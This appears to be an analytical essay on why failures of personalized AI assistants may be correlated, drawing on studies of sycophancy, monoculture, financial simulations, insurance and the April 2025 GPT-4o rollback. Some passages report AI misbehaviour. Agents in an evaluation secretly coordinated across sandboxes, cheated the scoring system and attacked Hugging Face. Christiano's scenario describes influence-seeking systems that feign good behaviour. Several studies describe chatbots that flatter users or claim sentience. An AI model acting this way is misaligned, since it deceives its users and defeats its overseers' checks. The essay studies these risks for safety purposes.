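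A user's choices can determine some parts of an answer while the model's defaults determine others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which drew on data-science contests among other evidence, found that choices programmers made themselves remained diverse, while choices they left to the model converged. If a programmer specifies the algorithm but not the software library, the algorithm may be unusual while the library is the one everyone else gets. A defect in that library would affect programs that otherwise look quite different.

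Similar content also recurs across different users' long conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics and then tried to create a church, while another repeatedly pasted a ritual message into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. But all 19 discussed awakening, consciousness or related themes, and the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one of the logs. Nine logs included pseudoscientific theories.

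If the model were only deferring to users who came up with their ideas independently, the same themes would not appear so often. The model may tend to talk about awakening by default, but the users may also have read the same stories, and a chatbot's consciousness is an obvious subject for a long conversation with one. These explanations are hard to separate in this sample because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, and 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o.

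Long conversations may also change users' views, which the deference model treats as fixed. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. If the user then came to believe the claim, memory could bring it back in later conversations as the user's own view. Many users of one model might come to share beliefs that began as its default, which would raise *r* without any outside event. Moore and colleagues did not test this, but if it happens, a snapshot of users' opinions may not be enough to predict future correlation.

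### Profiles, system prompts and fine-tuning

In the deference model, profiles and memory mainly raise *s*. A system prompt can also raise *s*, but it can change the default too. Companies with different prompts may therefore have different defaults, though all of one company's customers still share the same one. If the defaults of two products have correlation *d*, the last term in the formula becomes (1 − *s*)²*d*. Separate fine-tuning can change the default, the chance of deferring, or both.

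In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how the method of adapting a shared model affects correlated failure. They expected systems that share more components to fail the same people more often. Their measure divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so a value of 1 indicates independence. If two assistants each fail on 10 percent of questions and fail together on 8 percent, the value is 8, because independent failures would overlap on 1 percent.

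In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They used two methods: probing, which trains a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model, and fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch, with no shared base model. Probing produced more shared failures than fine-tuning, as they had expected, but the models trained from scratch had the most. They suspect that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's broader training helped the adapted models avoid.

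Probing also produced the most shared failures in experiments that adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four kinds of text classification. But fine-tuning all the weights produced no fewer shared failures than a method that left 99.92 percent of them unchanged, so the proportion of shared weights is a poor guide to how often systems fail together. These experiments measured joint failure, not identical outputs, and the systems were classifiers that performed different tasks. The results give reason not to infer correlation from shared components alone, but they do not show how strongly today's assistants are correlated.

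Kim and colleagues later found that errors are also more correlated among models with the same base architecture or a similar size. Researchers also disagree about how much harm shared systems do. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm for every decision raises the risk of excluding the same people everywhere.

The most direct evidence on system prompts comes from experiments that gave copies of one model different personas and measured how correlated the copies' errors were. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) did this with agents working on medical diagnosis, and its results can be compared with those of Begin and colleagues.

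| Experiment | Model | Error correlation with the same prompt | With different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Llama | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| *Social Chain of Thought* | Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 |
| *Social Chain of Thought* | Gemma-4 | 0.667 | 0.644 |

The reductions in the medical experiment are so small that they may be due to chance. Some personas make more difference than others. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.858 between an advocate and a domain expert, but only 0.516 between the advocate and a skeptic. On two harder datasets, the correlation between the advocate and the skeptic fell to 0.288 and 0.375. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), the errors of personas with more distinct perspectives were 19 percent less correlated than those of the comparison group, but these personas were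 less accurate individually. An operator that tells its assistant to look for flaws may therefore reduce correlation more than one that only gives it a new job title.

The personas had no personal stake in the answers to these questions, so the results mostly describe the default. They suggest that different system prompts reduce the correlation between defaults but usually leave much of it in place.

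Fine-tuning could change more, but the evidence is mixed. It can make a model's outputs more uniform on one task and more varied on another. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to play literary characters. On the five-point personality questionnaire, the effective number of answers fell from 3.36 to 1.36. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such training narrows the range of simulated people, but in their results for the ethical scenarios, the effective number rose from 2.99 to 4.27.

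That comparison used one fine-tuned model to play many people, whereas a company might fine-tune a separate copy for each customer. Copies trained on different data could have different defaults, and some might no longer defer to the user. But separate training does not guarantee different defaults, since the copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice developed similar internal changes.

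### Failures that only some users meet

Personalization can also reduce mechanism correlation, because a flaw may have no effect until something in a user's profile triggers it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a small share of sycophantic failures recurred for only a few personas, and assistants left out different useful options depending on a user's gender, age or health.

In the earlier example, the model had a 10 percent chance of a flaw that raised the failure rate from 1 to 50 percent for all users. Suppose instead that the model certainly has the flaw, but it raises the failure rate only for the 10 percent of users whose profiles mention a chronic illness. The average failure rate is still 5.9 percent. But if illness is independent from one user to the next, the error correlation between two random deployments falls from 0.39 to zero. Out of a million deployments, about 59,000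 would fail, rather than either 10,000 or 500,000 depending on whether the model has the flaw.

An insurer would much prefer the second situation, because it could predict its losses. The second situation is worse for people with a chronic illness, because about 50,000 of the 59,000 failures occur among these 100,000 users. The company might also take longer to notice the problem, because a test with random users would show a low failure rate and no correlation. The problem would become clear only if it compared users with and without the illness.

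Such failures may be hard to remove with a better prompt. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini offered 86.5 percent of the useful options without personal context and 39.1 percent with it. Asking the model to consider whether it needed the personal information raised the second figure to 45.4 percent.

### When correlation falls and when it returns

When an assistant knows its users' views and those views affect its answers, personalization shifts the source of correlation between outputs from the model to the users. If the users' views are also nearly independent of one another, personalization can remove most of the correlation. Users who share a newspaper, a religion or an employer may still get similar answers within each group, even if answers across the whole population look varied.

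A sudden event can restore the correlation in two ways. If the event gives most users the same belief, deferential assistants will repeat it. If the event is so new that users have no opinion to repeat, the assistants may all give their default answer. In the first week of an unfamiliar epidemic, for example, a million users might ask whether to take a certain drug. The assistants might give them all the same advice, even if their profiles differed in every other respect.

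The software that personalizes assistants can also restore the correlation between their outputs. If an update to a memory system added the same false statement to every user's summary, deferential assistants would treat it as something each user believed. A mistake in an operator's system prompt could have the same effect across that operator's customers.

Reducing sycophancy may make outputs more correlated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants might ignore profiles or summarize them differently when a task calls for factual correction. If this lowered *s* from 0.9 to 0.5 in the deference model, with *r* at 0.1 and a default that is right 95 percent of the time, two deployments would both be wrong on about 9 percent of questions instead of 23 percent. But the correlation between their outputs would triple, from 0.091 to 0.275. On the 5 percent of questions where the default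 is wrong, an average of 75 percent of deployments would fail, up from 55 percent.

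## Catastrophes that require many deployments to act alike

A bank can repay any one of its customers, but it may fail if most of them ask for their money on the same morning. Cases like this are the basis of an argument that output correlation is what makes simultaneous AI failures catastrophic. The argument has three premises:

1. A sudden catastrophe requires a load that a shared system, such as a bank, a market or a power grid, cannot absorb.
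2. Loads add up only if they push the system the same way at about the same time.
3. When personalized assistants fail, they push in different ways, because their users believe and want different things.

If all three are true, a shared mechanism can't cause a sudden catastrophe by itself. For example, a million sycophantic assistants giving bad advice would hardly move the bond market unless something also made their advice alike.

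The premise that a system collapses only under a load it cannot absorb is hard to dispute, but it limits the argument to sudden collapses of shared systems. The argument does not cover gradual harm or the sum of many private losses. Its claims about how loads add up and how personalized assistants fail are easier to doubt.

### A million assistants with 1,000 dollars each

Suppose a million assistants each trade $1,000 of the same bond, buying or selling as their user prefers. (The numbers are invented.) If a share *p* of the users want to sell, net sales are $1 billion × (2*p* − 1).

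| What the assistants follow | Sales | Purchases | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' independent views, evenly split | about $500 million | about $500 million | typically about $1 million, either way |
| Users' views, split 52 to 48 | $520 million | $480 million | $40 million |
| Users' views, split 90 to 10 | $900 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| One shared recommendation to sell | $1 billion | none | $1 billion |

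The assistants trade a billion dollars in every row, and they all defer to their users in the first three. Someone who measured only how often the assistants deferred could not tell a quiet day from a crash.

Whether a net flow does damage depends on how much the market can absorb. If this one can absorb 200 million dollars in a day, a 52 to 48 split is harmless, but anything more lopsided than 60 to 40 exceeds the limit. A recommendation shared by only some of the assistants can reach that limit. If 200,000 assistants recommend selling and the other assistants' users divide evenly between buying and selling, the net sale is already 200 million dollars. Timing matters as much as direction, since a billion dollars of sales spread over 250 trading days comes to only 4 million a day.

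The example supports the argument, but it also shows that sycophancy can contribute to a crash. When 90 percent of users want to sell and 10 percent want to buy, deferential assistants produce 80 percent of the net flow that a shared recommendation would. Sycophancy, as a shared mechanism, may also increase the net flow without changing its direction, which depends on the users' views. If only one user in ten on each side would trade without encouragement, the net sale is 80 million dollars. If sycophantic assistants persuade everyone to trade, it rises to 800 million.

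### When a common shock cancels out

A mathematical analysis of AI agents in finance seems at first to contradict the argument. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a "fleet" of agents that share one underlying model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views. They write the harm that agent *k* causes as

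*L*<sub>k</sub> = *a*<sub>k</sub>*J* + ξ<sub>k</sub>

*J* is a shock common to the whole fleet (such as a bad model update), *a*<sub>k</sub> is how strongly the shock affects agent *k*, and ξ<sub>k</sub> is harm unrelated to the other agents. In a large fleet, the separate harms average out to a predictable level, but the common shock does not.

In their numerical example, the shock has a 3 percent chance of occurring and adds 1 unit of harm per agent to an average of 0.15 from separate causes, so expected harm is 0.18 per agent. They measure the risk of a bad outcome with expected shortfall, which here is the average harm per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases. The shock occurs in three of those five percentage points, where harm is 1.15, and not in the other two, where harm is 0.15. Expected shortfall is therefore 0.75, about four times the expected harm, and adding more agents does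 not reduce it.

This result holds when the average of the *a*<sub>k</sub> is 1. Harm in this model is never negative, so one agent's harm can't offset another's. If *L*<sub>k</sub> stands for orders to sell, with purchases counted as negative, *a*<sub>k</sub> can be 1 for one user and −1 for another. The average of the *a*<sub>k</sub> is then 0.04 when users split 52 to 48, 0.8 when they split 90 to 10, and 1 when all the assistants give the same recommendation. When it is zero, the shock disappears from the fleet's average.

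So the theorem and the three-premise argument are compatible. A shared fault can diversify away almost completely when the quantity at risk is a price, or anything else that opposite actions can offset, but it does not diversify away when that quantity is a total of harms.

### Trading agents that read the same commentary

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* shows what can happen when agents do push in the same direction. Its simulated market had one asset, whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. In each of 100 rounds, agents saw the price and a noisy estimate of the true value, then decided how much to buy or sell. They traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. All the agents in a run used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small version of Gemini 2.0.

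When the agents had accurate information, acting alike mostly helped. As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. When all the traders were agents, the price was off by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The agents bought when the price was below the true value and sold when it was above it, which is how traders keep a price near its value.

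The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in every round. All eight claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. In this condition, the average error reached five to seven times its baseline. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the eight comments were generic and pointed in no consistent direction. With the false comments, 68 percent of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's. The more capable models did worse, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

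One false story was enough to make the agents act alike with each of the three models, which came from two companies. But the agents had no users with different views, and they started with identical portfolios. According to the paper, the identical portfolios themselves made the agents behave alike, because they ran out of cash or stock at similar times. Personalized assistants that manage different people's savings would have users with different views and different portfolios.

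The experiment has other limits. The comments told the agents what to do, so the experiment partly measures obedience to false instructions. Each condition with comments had only three runs. Correlation "matters most in the tail", according to the paper, but the experiment measured average error and volatility, not the size of rare, extreme losses. The simulation also could not test whether opposite orders cancel, because that is built into its price rule, which moves the price each round in proportion to total purchases minus total sales.

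The paper's claim that a shared supplier doesn't matter also rests on little evidence. In a separate experiment, seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, then correlated the remainder. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, while a shared supplier had no significant effect. But the paper lists only two models from each of four companies, so no more than three of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. The much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company.

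Sudden, synchronized selling has happened in real markets. The paper cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly 1 trillion dollars of market value. Most of that value soon returned, so synchronized action isn't always a catastrophe, even on a very large scale. The outcome also depends on whether the system recovers before the damage spreads to banks, pensions or jobs.

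### Different failures that need the same responders

Failures can overload a shared system even when the outputs have little in common. For example, one assistant might advise a person to stop taking insulin, another might advise someone to take twice the safe dose of a blood thinner, and a third might advise someone to wait out chest pain. All three people may arrive at the same emergency department.

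Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the department can treat 300 patients a day and usually sees 250. If assistants serve a million people in the area and bad advice causes a medical emergency for one in 10,000 of them on a given day, 100 more patients arrive and the department is 50 over capacity. The extra patients strain it whether they all made the same mistake or 100 different ones.

A defender of the argument could reply that these outputs are alike if we compare them by their effect on whatever is at risk, because all of this advice fills the emergency department. This reply preserves the claim that loads must push the same way, but undermines the claim that personalized failures push in different ways. A purchase can offset a sale, but no assistant's mistake frees a hospital bed to offset one that another mistake fills. Nearly every failure likewise adds to the work of fire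 crews, fraud investigators and the teams that restore failed computer systems.

The failures still have to happen at about the same time. If the same 100 emergencies are spread over ten days, the department sees 260 patients a day and copes. Sycophancy is a constant defect, so by itself it probably produces this steadier pattern. A hospital can hire staff for a constant extra load, but it would have more trouble if a heat wave or an epidemic led many people to ask for medical advice in the same week.

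Nagaraj and Lee describe how such a week can reduce the capacity to respond just as demand rises. They compare the harm that agents could do with the harm that human reviewers and other controls could contain, and weight each by current conditions. In one example, the potential harm is 1 and the capacity to contain it is 1.5. In normal conditions, the weights are 0.3 and 1, which leaves a margin of 1.2. Under stress, more of the agents' potential for harm becomes active and reviewers fall behind, so the weights become 2.2 and 0.4. The harm is then 1.6 more than the controls can contain, although nobody has changed the agents or the controls. The weights are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible for any team that checks cases by hand.

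Different failures can also make each other worse. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old game consoles. One agent orders a huge stock at the current price. Another raises the price by 250 percent, so almost nobody buys. Either action might have been reasonable alone, but together they leave the retailer with warehouses full of consoles it can't sell.

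In medical billing, failures can cancel out on one measure and add up on another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes hospitals whose agents inflate bills and insurers whose agents deny claims too readily. Total payments might end up near the right level because the two errors offset each other. But staff on both sides would have more disputes to handle, and some patients would presumably have valid claims denied.

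Both cases are hypothetical. Complementary failures seem less likely to cause a catastrophe than a surge of separate mistakes that all need the same responders, because random mistakes rarely fit together.

### Events that align users

A rumor that most users believe, like the bank rumor in the deference model, could move a population from the table's 52-to-48 row to its 90-to-10 row in one morning.

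One agent's mistaken public message can lead many people to act alike, even with no correlation among assistants. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a city's power grid reports after an outage that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean that the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands of people turn on their appliances, the fragile substation overloads, and a worse blackout follows.

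Personal assistants could make such a surge smaller or larger. If each resident's assistant advised a different time to switch things on, demand would rise gradually. If every assistant passed on the announcement, more people would hear it and the surge might be worse. Personalization helps only if it changes when people act, which matching a user's tone or opinions does not do.

### Do people adopt the models' errors?

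Agents that trade or send orders can put load on a shared system directly, while an assistant that only gives advice does so through its users. If users ignore the advice, even identical outputs do no harm.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined how similar models' errors are and whether people adopt them. It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after the outcomes were known. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Excluding 154 events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training changed the correlations little.

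This measure can exaggerate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 50 percentage points too low whenever an event happened and 50 points too high whenever it did not. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the questions, which is the baseline problem that Jo and colleagues raised. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault, since all three models overestimated the chance of events happening, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

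To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, the study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It compared the site's combined human forecast from before that month with the first one recorded after February 1, 2023. The human forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models were often right, so people who just followed the news would have moved the same way. Once the study controlled for movement towards the true outcome, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

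That is weak evidence that people are safe from the models' errors. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to copy them. And the study queried its models in 2025 but tested whether they influenced forecasts from early 2023, when people could not have used them.

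The study also found that the models' errors resembled those people made before ChatGPT launched. Across five subject areas, the average errors had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of events by about 25 percentage points. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, but with only five subject areas, the change could easily be due to chance.

If the earlier resemblance is real, it is evidence that models' default answers follow what people already believe. An assistant that defers to its user would then tend to make the same mistake as one that gives its default answer, so personalized failures would have different effects less often than the three-premise argument assumes.

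### Agents that exchange messages

Agents can also come to act alike by communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorized, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members went to OpenAI for the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

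According to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them used the board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

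Nagaraj and Lee offer a simple model of how harmful behavior might spread among agents that can reach one another. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. If the average is above one, the outbreak can reach a large part of the fleet. Agents can spread a fault through technical links, such as shared passwords, or by persuading one another. In one example, technical links alone produce 0.8 new cases per compromised agent, so the fleet seems safe. Persuasion adds 0.4, and an outbreak at the combined rate of 1.2 can reach 31 percent of the fleet. This assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread the fault by both routes. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, the two rates can't be added together, and this fleet remains safe.

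Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can fail together without sharing a model or a fault. In their example, agents normally copy 10 percent of the average harmful behavior around them but copy 60 percent in a crisis. This raises average harm from 0.17 to 0.38, however many agents there are and however different their models. Nobody has tested whether agents do copy one another more in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human professionals. Agents may therefore be less inclined to follow a crowd than people are.

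The Hugging Face incident is a real example of agents converging on one course of action, but it is weak evidence about personalized assistants that don't communicate. The agents worked on the same evaluation under the same scoring system, had no users influencing them in different ways, and had days to exchange ideas on a shared board. Without the board, they might have cheated in many different ways, or most of them might not have found a way to cheat. Even with it, about 500 agents seem not to have joined the attack. The investigators studied this case because something had gone wrong, so it is also weak evidence of how often agents with a shared channel converge on a harmful plan.

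The incident is better evidence that developers can be wrong about which deployments are isolated. These agents were supposed to be separate but found a way to communicate. Personal assistants that read email, edit shared documents and browse the web could already leave text for one another there. An operator that relies on differences between users to keep deployments from failing together would need to check those channels too.

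### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe in which many automated systems fail at around the same time. He supposes that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence. These systems behave well as long as doing so brings them more influence, so people come to rely on them. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and at that point the systems no longer gain by cooperating.

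The collapse might begin with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems malfunction and worsen the disturbance. Other systems then fail because they face conditions unlike those they were trained for, and frightened people make further mistakes.

Christiano uses "correlated" mainly to describe how often systems fail together within a short period. His scenario doesn't require identical outputs. A system that runs a port, one that trades bonds and one that controls drones would do different things when they failed, but each failure would remove something people need in order to recover. The scenario also relies on contagion, because each failure worsens conditions for the systems that still work.

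It is therefore more like the emergency department than the bond market. Failures of different kinds add up because they use the same capacity to recover, and one port's failure does not offset another's. The three-premise argument holds only if "the same way" includes any reduction in that capacity, and in that case personalized failures would often push the same way.

The variety of users' opinions would offer little protection in this scenario, because the failure does not depend on what users believe. For the same reason, the experiments on sycophancy are poor evidence about it. A sycophantic assistant keeps serving its user, though badly, and its failures are spread over time and visible to anyone who looks. Christiano's systems would behave well in ordinary tests and stop behaving well when conditions changed, so the same event that strained society's ability to respond could also set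 off the failures.

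## Harm that requires only a shared mechanism

Suppose an assistant tells a man that he owes his sister no apology, and he never makes one. The harm stays between the two of them. It puts no load on a bank or a hospital, so the argument from shared loads leaves it out. But the same thing can happen in a great many families whose assistants run on one model. An opposing argument holds that a shared mechanism can do enormous damage in this way, even if no two assistants say the same thing:

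1. Some harm falls on each user separately, and these harms add up.
2. The total depends on how many deployments fail, not on whether their outputs match.
3. A shared mechanism makes that number very large or very small.
4. Because the outputs differ, people are slow to notice that the failures have one source.

### Harms that add up and harms that cancel

Some private losses add nothing to the total harm. If an assistant encourages its user to sell a share too cheaply, the buyer gains what the seller loses, and together they lose only the trading fees. The first premise requires losses that are not offset by someone else's gain, such as the loss of a friendship.

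Some of the best evidence concerns quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) compared 11 models' answers to about 3,000 requests for personal advice with answers from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments. Among answers that took a clear position, the human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39.1 percent of the time, and the models did so between 77.2 and 94.3 percent of the time. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When people described harmful acts, such as lying or faking a signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

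*Science* published a later version of the study in March 2026. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the models endorsed users "49% more often than humans". That figure is almost certainly in percentage points. A 49 percent increase on the human rate of 39.1 percent would be about 58 percent, well below the rate for the least agreeable model. For the forum posts, the human rate was zero by design, so a relative increase cannot be calculated. The preprint gives gaps of 47 points for general advice and 51 for the forum posts, which average 49. The models endorsed people seeking general advice at least about twice as often as the human advisers did.

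However, Cheng and colleagues excluded from the comparison answers that took no clear position, which made up more than half of every model's answers to the general questions. As a share of all answers, two of the models gave explicit endorsement about as often as humans did. The human baseline may also be severe, since a blunt verdict can win approval on Reddit that it would not win in person.

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, to test how such advice affects people. The version in *Science* had more than 2,400 participants, according to Stanford University. In one experiment, people read a description of a family dispute and an AI model's reply, and imagined that they were the person asking. In the other, people talked to a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Both experiments used GPT-4o and randomly assigned participants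 to receive approval or disapproval.

| Difference between the approving and the disapproving AI, on seven-point scales | Reading about a dispute | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects did not depend reliably on age, personality or experience with AI. This supports the additive argument, because it suggests that the harm extends beyond a small group of unusually suggestible people.

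But the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told the "non-sycophantic" model to treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which no company's assistant does. The sycophantic version was closer to real products. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 continued the same conversations without these instructions, they endorsed users at rates similar to the sycophantic version's. The table therefore shows the difference between an assistant that approves and one that condemns, not how far an ordinary assistant moves people from where they would have ended up alone.

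We also can't say that the participants in the live experiment should have apologized, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party, and heard only one side. They measured intentions straight after the conversation, so someone who felt vindicated then might still have called the other person later.

If the effect does last, adding up the cases is a reasonable approximation. Suppose two people have quarreled, each would apologize with probability 0.5, and one apology is enough to end the quarrel. The quarrel then ends 75 percent of the time. This falls to 70 percent if a sycophantic assistant lowers one person's probability to 0.4, and to 64 percent if both people consult such assistants. The total loss is 11 percentage points, slightly more than the 10 points a simple sum would give, because the second assistant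 also lowers the chance that the other person will make up for a missing apology.

### How many deployments fail

If *N* deployments each fail with probability *p*, and a failure does harm *h* on average, the expected total harm is *N* × *p* × *h*. The outputs affect this total only through *h*. For example, an assistant that approves of a rude text message does less harm than one that approves of stopping insulin. The total does not depend on whether two outputs match, so the second premise holds for any harm that adds up across deployments.

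The error correlation does not enter either. A million deployments that fail 5.9 percent of the time produce 59,000 failures on average, whether they fail independently or all together. What correlation changes is how far the actual number can stray from that average:

standard deviation of the number of failures = √(*N* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ))

When ρ is zero, the standard deviation is about 236, and the number of failures will nearly always fall between 58,000 and 60,000. When ρ is 0.39, as in the earlier example of a model that may or may not have a flaw, the standard deviation is about 147,000. So the third premise is true while people do not know whether a model has the flaw. Once they know, they can predict the number of failures, though it may be enormous.

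Sycophancy tests suggest that the range is wide in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models. If a million people sent messages like those in SycoDrift to the least sycophantic model, about 1,800 would get a bad answer. With the most sycophantic, nearly 480,000 would. If those people were spread evenly over all 14 models, the share would be close to the average of 22 percent. When everyone uses the same model, how many get a bad answer depends on which model it is.

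### How insurers treat simultaneous claims

Insurers care about the number of failures because they pay for each one. They use the term accumulation risk for the risk that one cause will lead to claims under many policies at once. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer can pay for them out of regular premiums, but an earthquake can damage every house in a city on the same day.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides the accumulation risk from AI agents into three kinds. It uses "correlation" in a narrower sense than the formula above does.

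| Kind of risk | What links the losses | Example from the report | Nearest equivalent among deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Many customers depend on one supplier | A flaw in a model from one of the few big providers | A shared mechanism |
| Correlation | Independent deployments meet the same outside trigger | A court ruling that makes AI developers liable for more kinds of harm | A common cause outside the model |
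| Systemic risk | Agents interact | Bing's chatbot read users' posts about its "evil" persona, which made the persona easier to bring out | Contagion |

None of the three requires identical outputs. The court ruling is the clearest case because it doesn't change what any assistant says. An architect, a pharmacist and a travel agent might each have had an assistant that approved a mistaken plan. After the ruling, each of them could face a claim that would have failed earlier.

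A shared flaw works the same way. Suppose every failure in the uncertain-flaw example leads to a $2,000 claim. If the flaw is present, the insurer pays about $1 billion, whether half a million customers received the same bad recommendation or each received a different one.

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply models for about 80 percent of the market. They list OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o as a single point of failure, alongside more conventional software flaws. They add that the danger is limited because each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready.

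A backup provider is more useful against an outage than against sycophancy. When a model stops responding, software can detect this and switch to the backup within seconds. A sycophantic model still responds promptly and its users are often pleased, so the operator gets no signal to switch.

For now, insurers mostly avoid accumulation risk. They exclude large outages at model providers from their policies and cap payouts in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure the risk instead, and suggest they might one day track how prone the agents in use are to sycophancy. They also recommend that contracts define when several claims count as one loss. This definition could matter a lot for personalized assistants. If claims count as one loss only when the outputs were the same, half a million sycophantic answers are half a million small losses, many of them perhaps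 below the customer's deductible. If a common defect in the model is enough, those answers are one loss with one payout limit.

Several of the report's contributors work for insurers, and its lead author works for a company that maintains a safety standard for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the market they describe. Their account also covers only harms that someone can file a claim for, which leaves out harms such as never receiving an apology.

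### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update shows how a developer can release a shared failure without noticing. The rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Users have different doubts and reasons to be angry, so this is a shared mechanism with many outputs.

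OpenAI's two accounts explain the cause a little differently. In the first, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, from May 2, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but calls this an early assessment.

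Before the release, OpenAI ran standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality, general usefulness and similar subjects, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. A small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test against the old one and seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' unease.

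The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it partly measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had used as a reward. If people give an assistant higher ratings for agreeing with them, training on those ratings makes it more agreeable, and a test based on them then shows an improvement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic model's answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

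OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post from April 29 in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that free users were back on the old version and paying users would follow, hopefully that day.

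This is a problem for the fourth premise, because the company needed only about two days after the full release to see that something was wrong, even though the outputs differed from user to user. Two features of the case probably helped. The change was sudden, so people could compare the assistant with the one they had used the week before. It was also obvious in style, and the outputs shared a tone because flattery sounds much the same whether the subject is a business plan or a poem.

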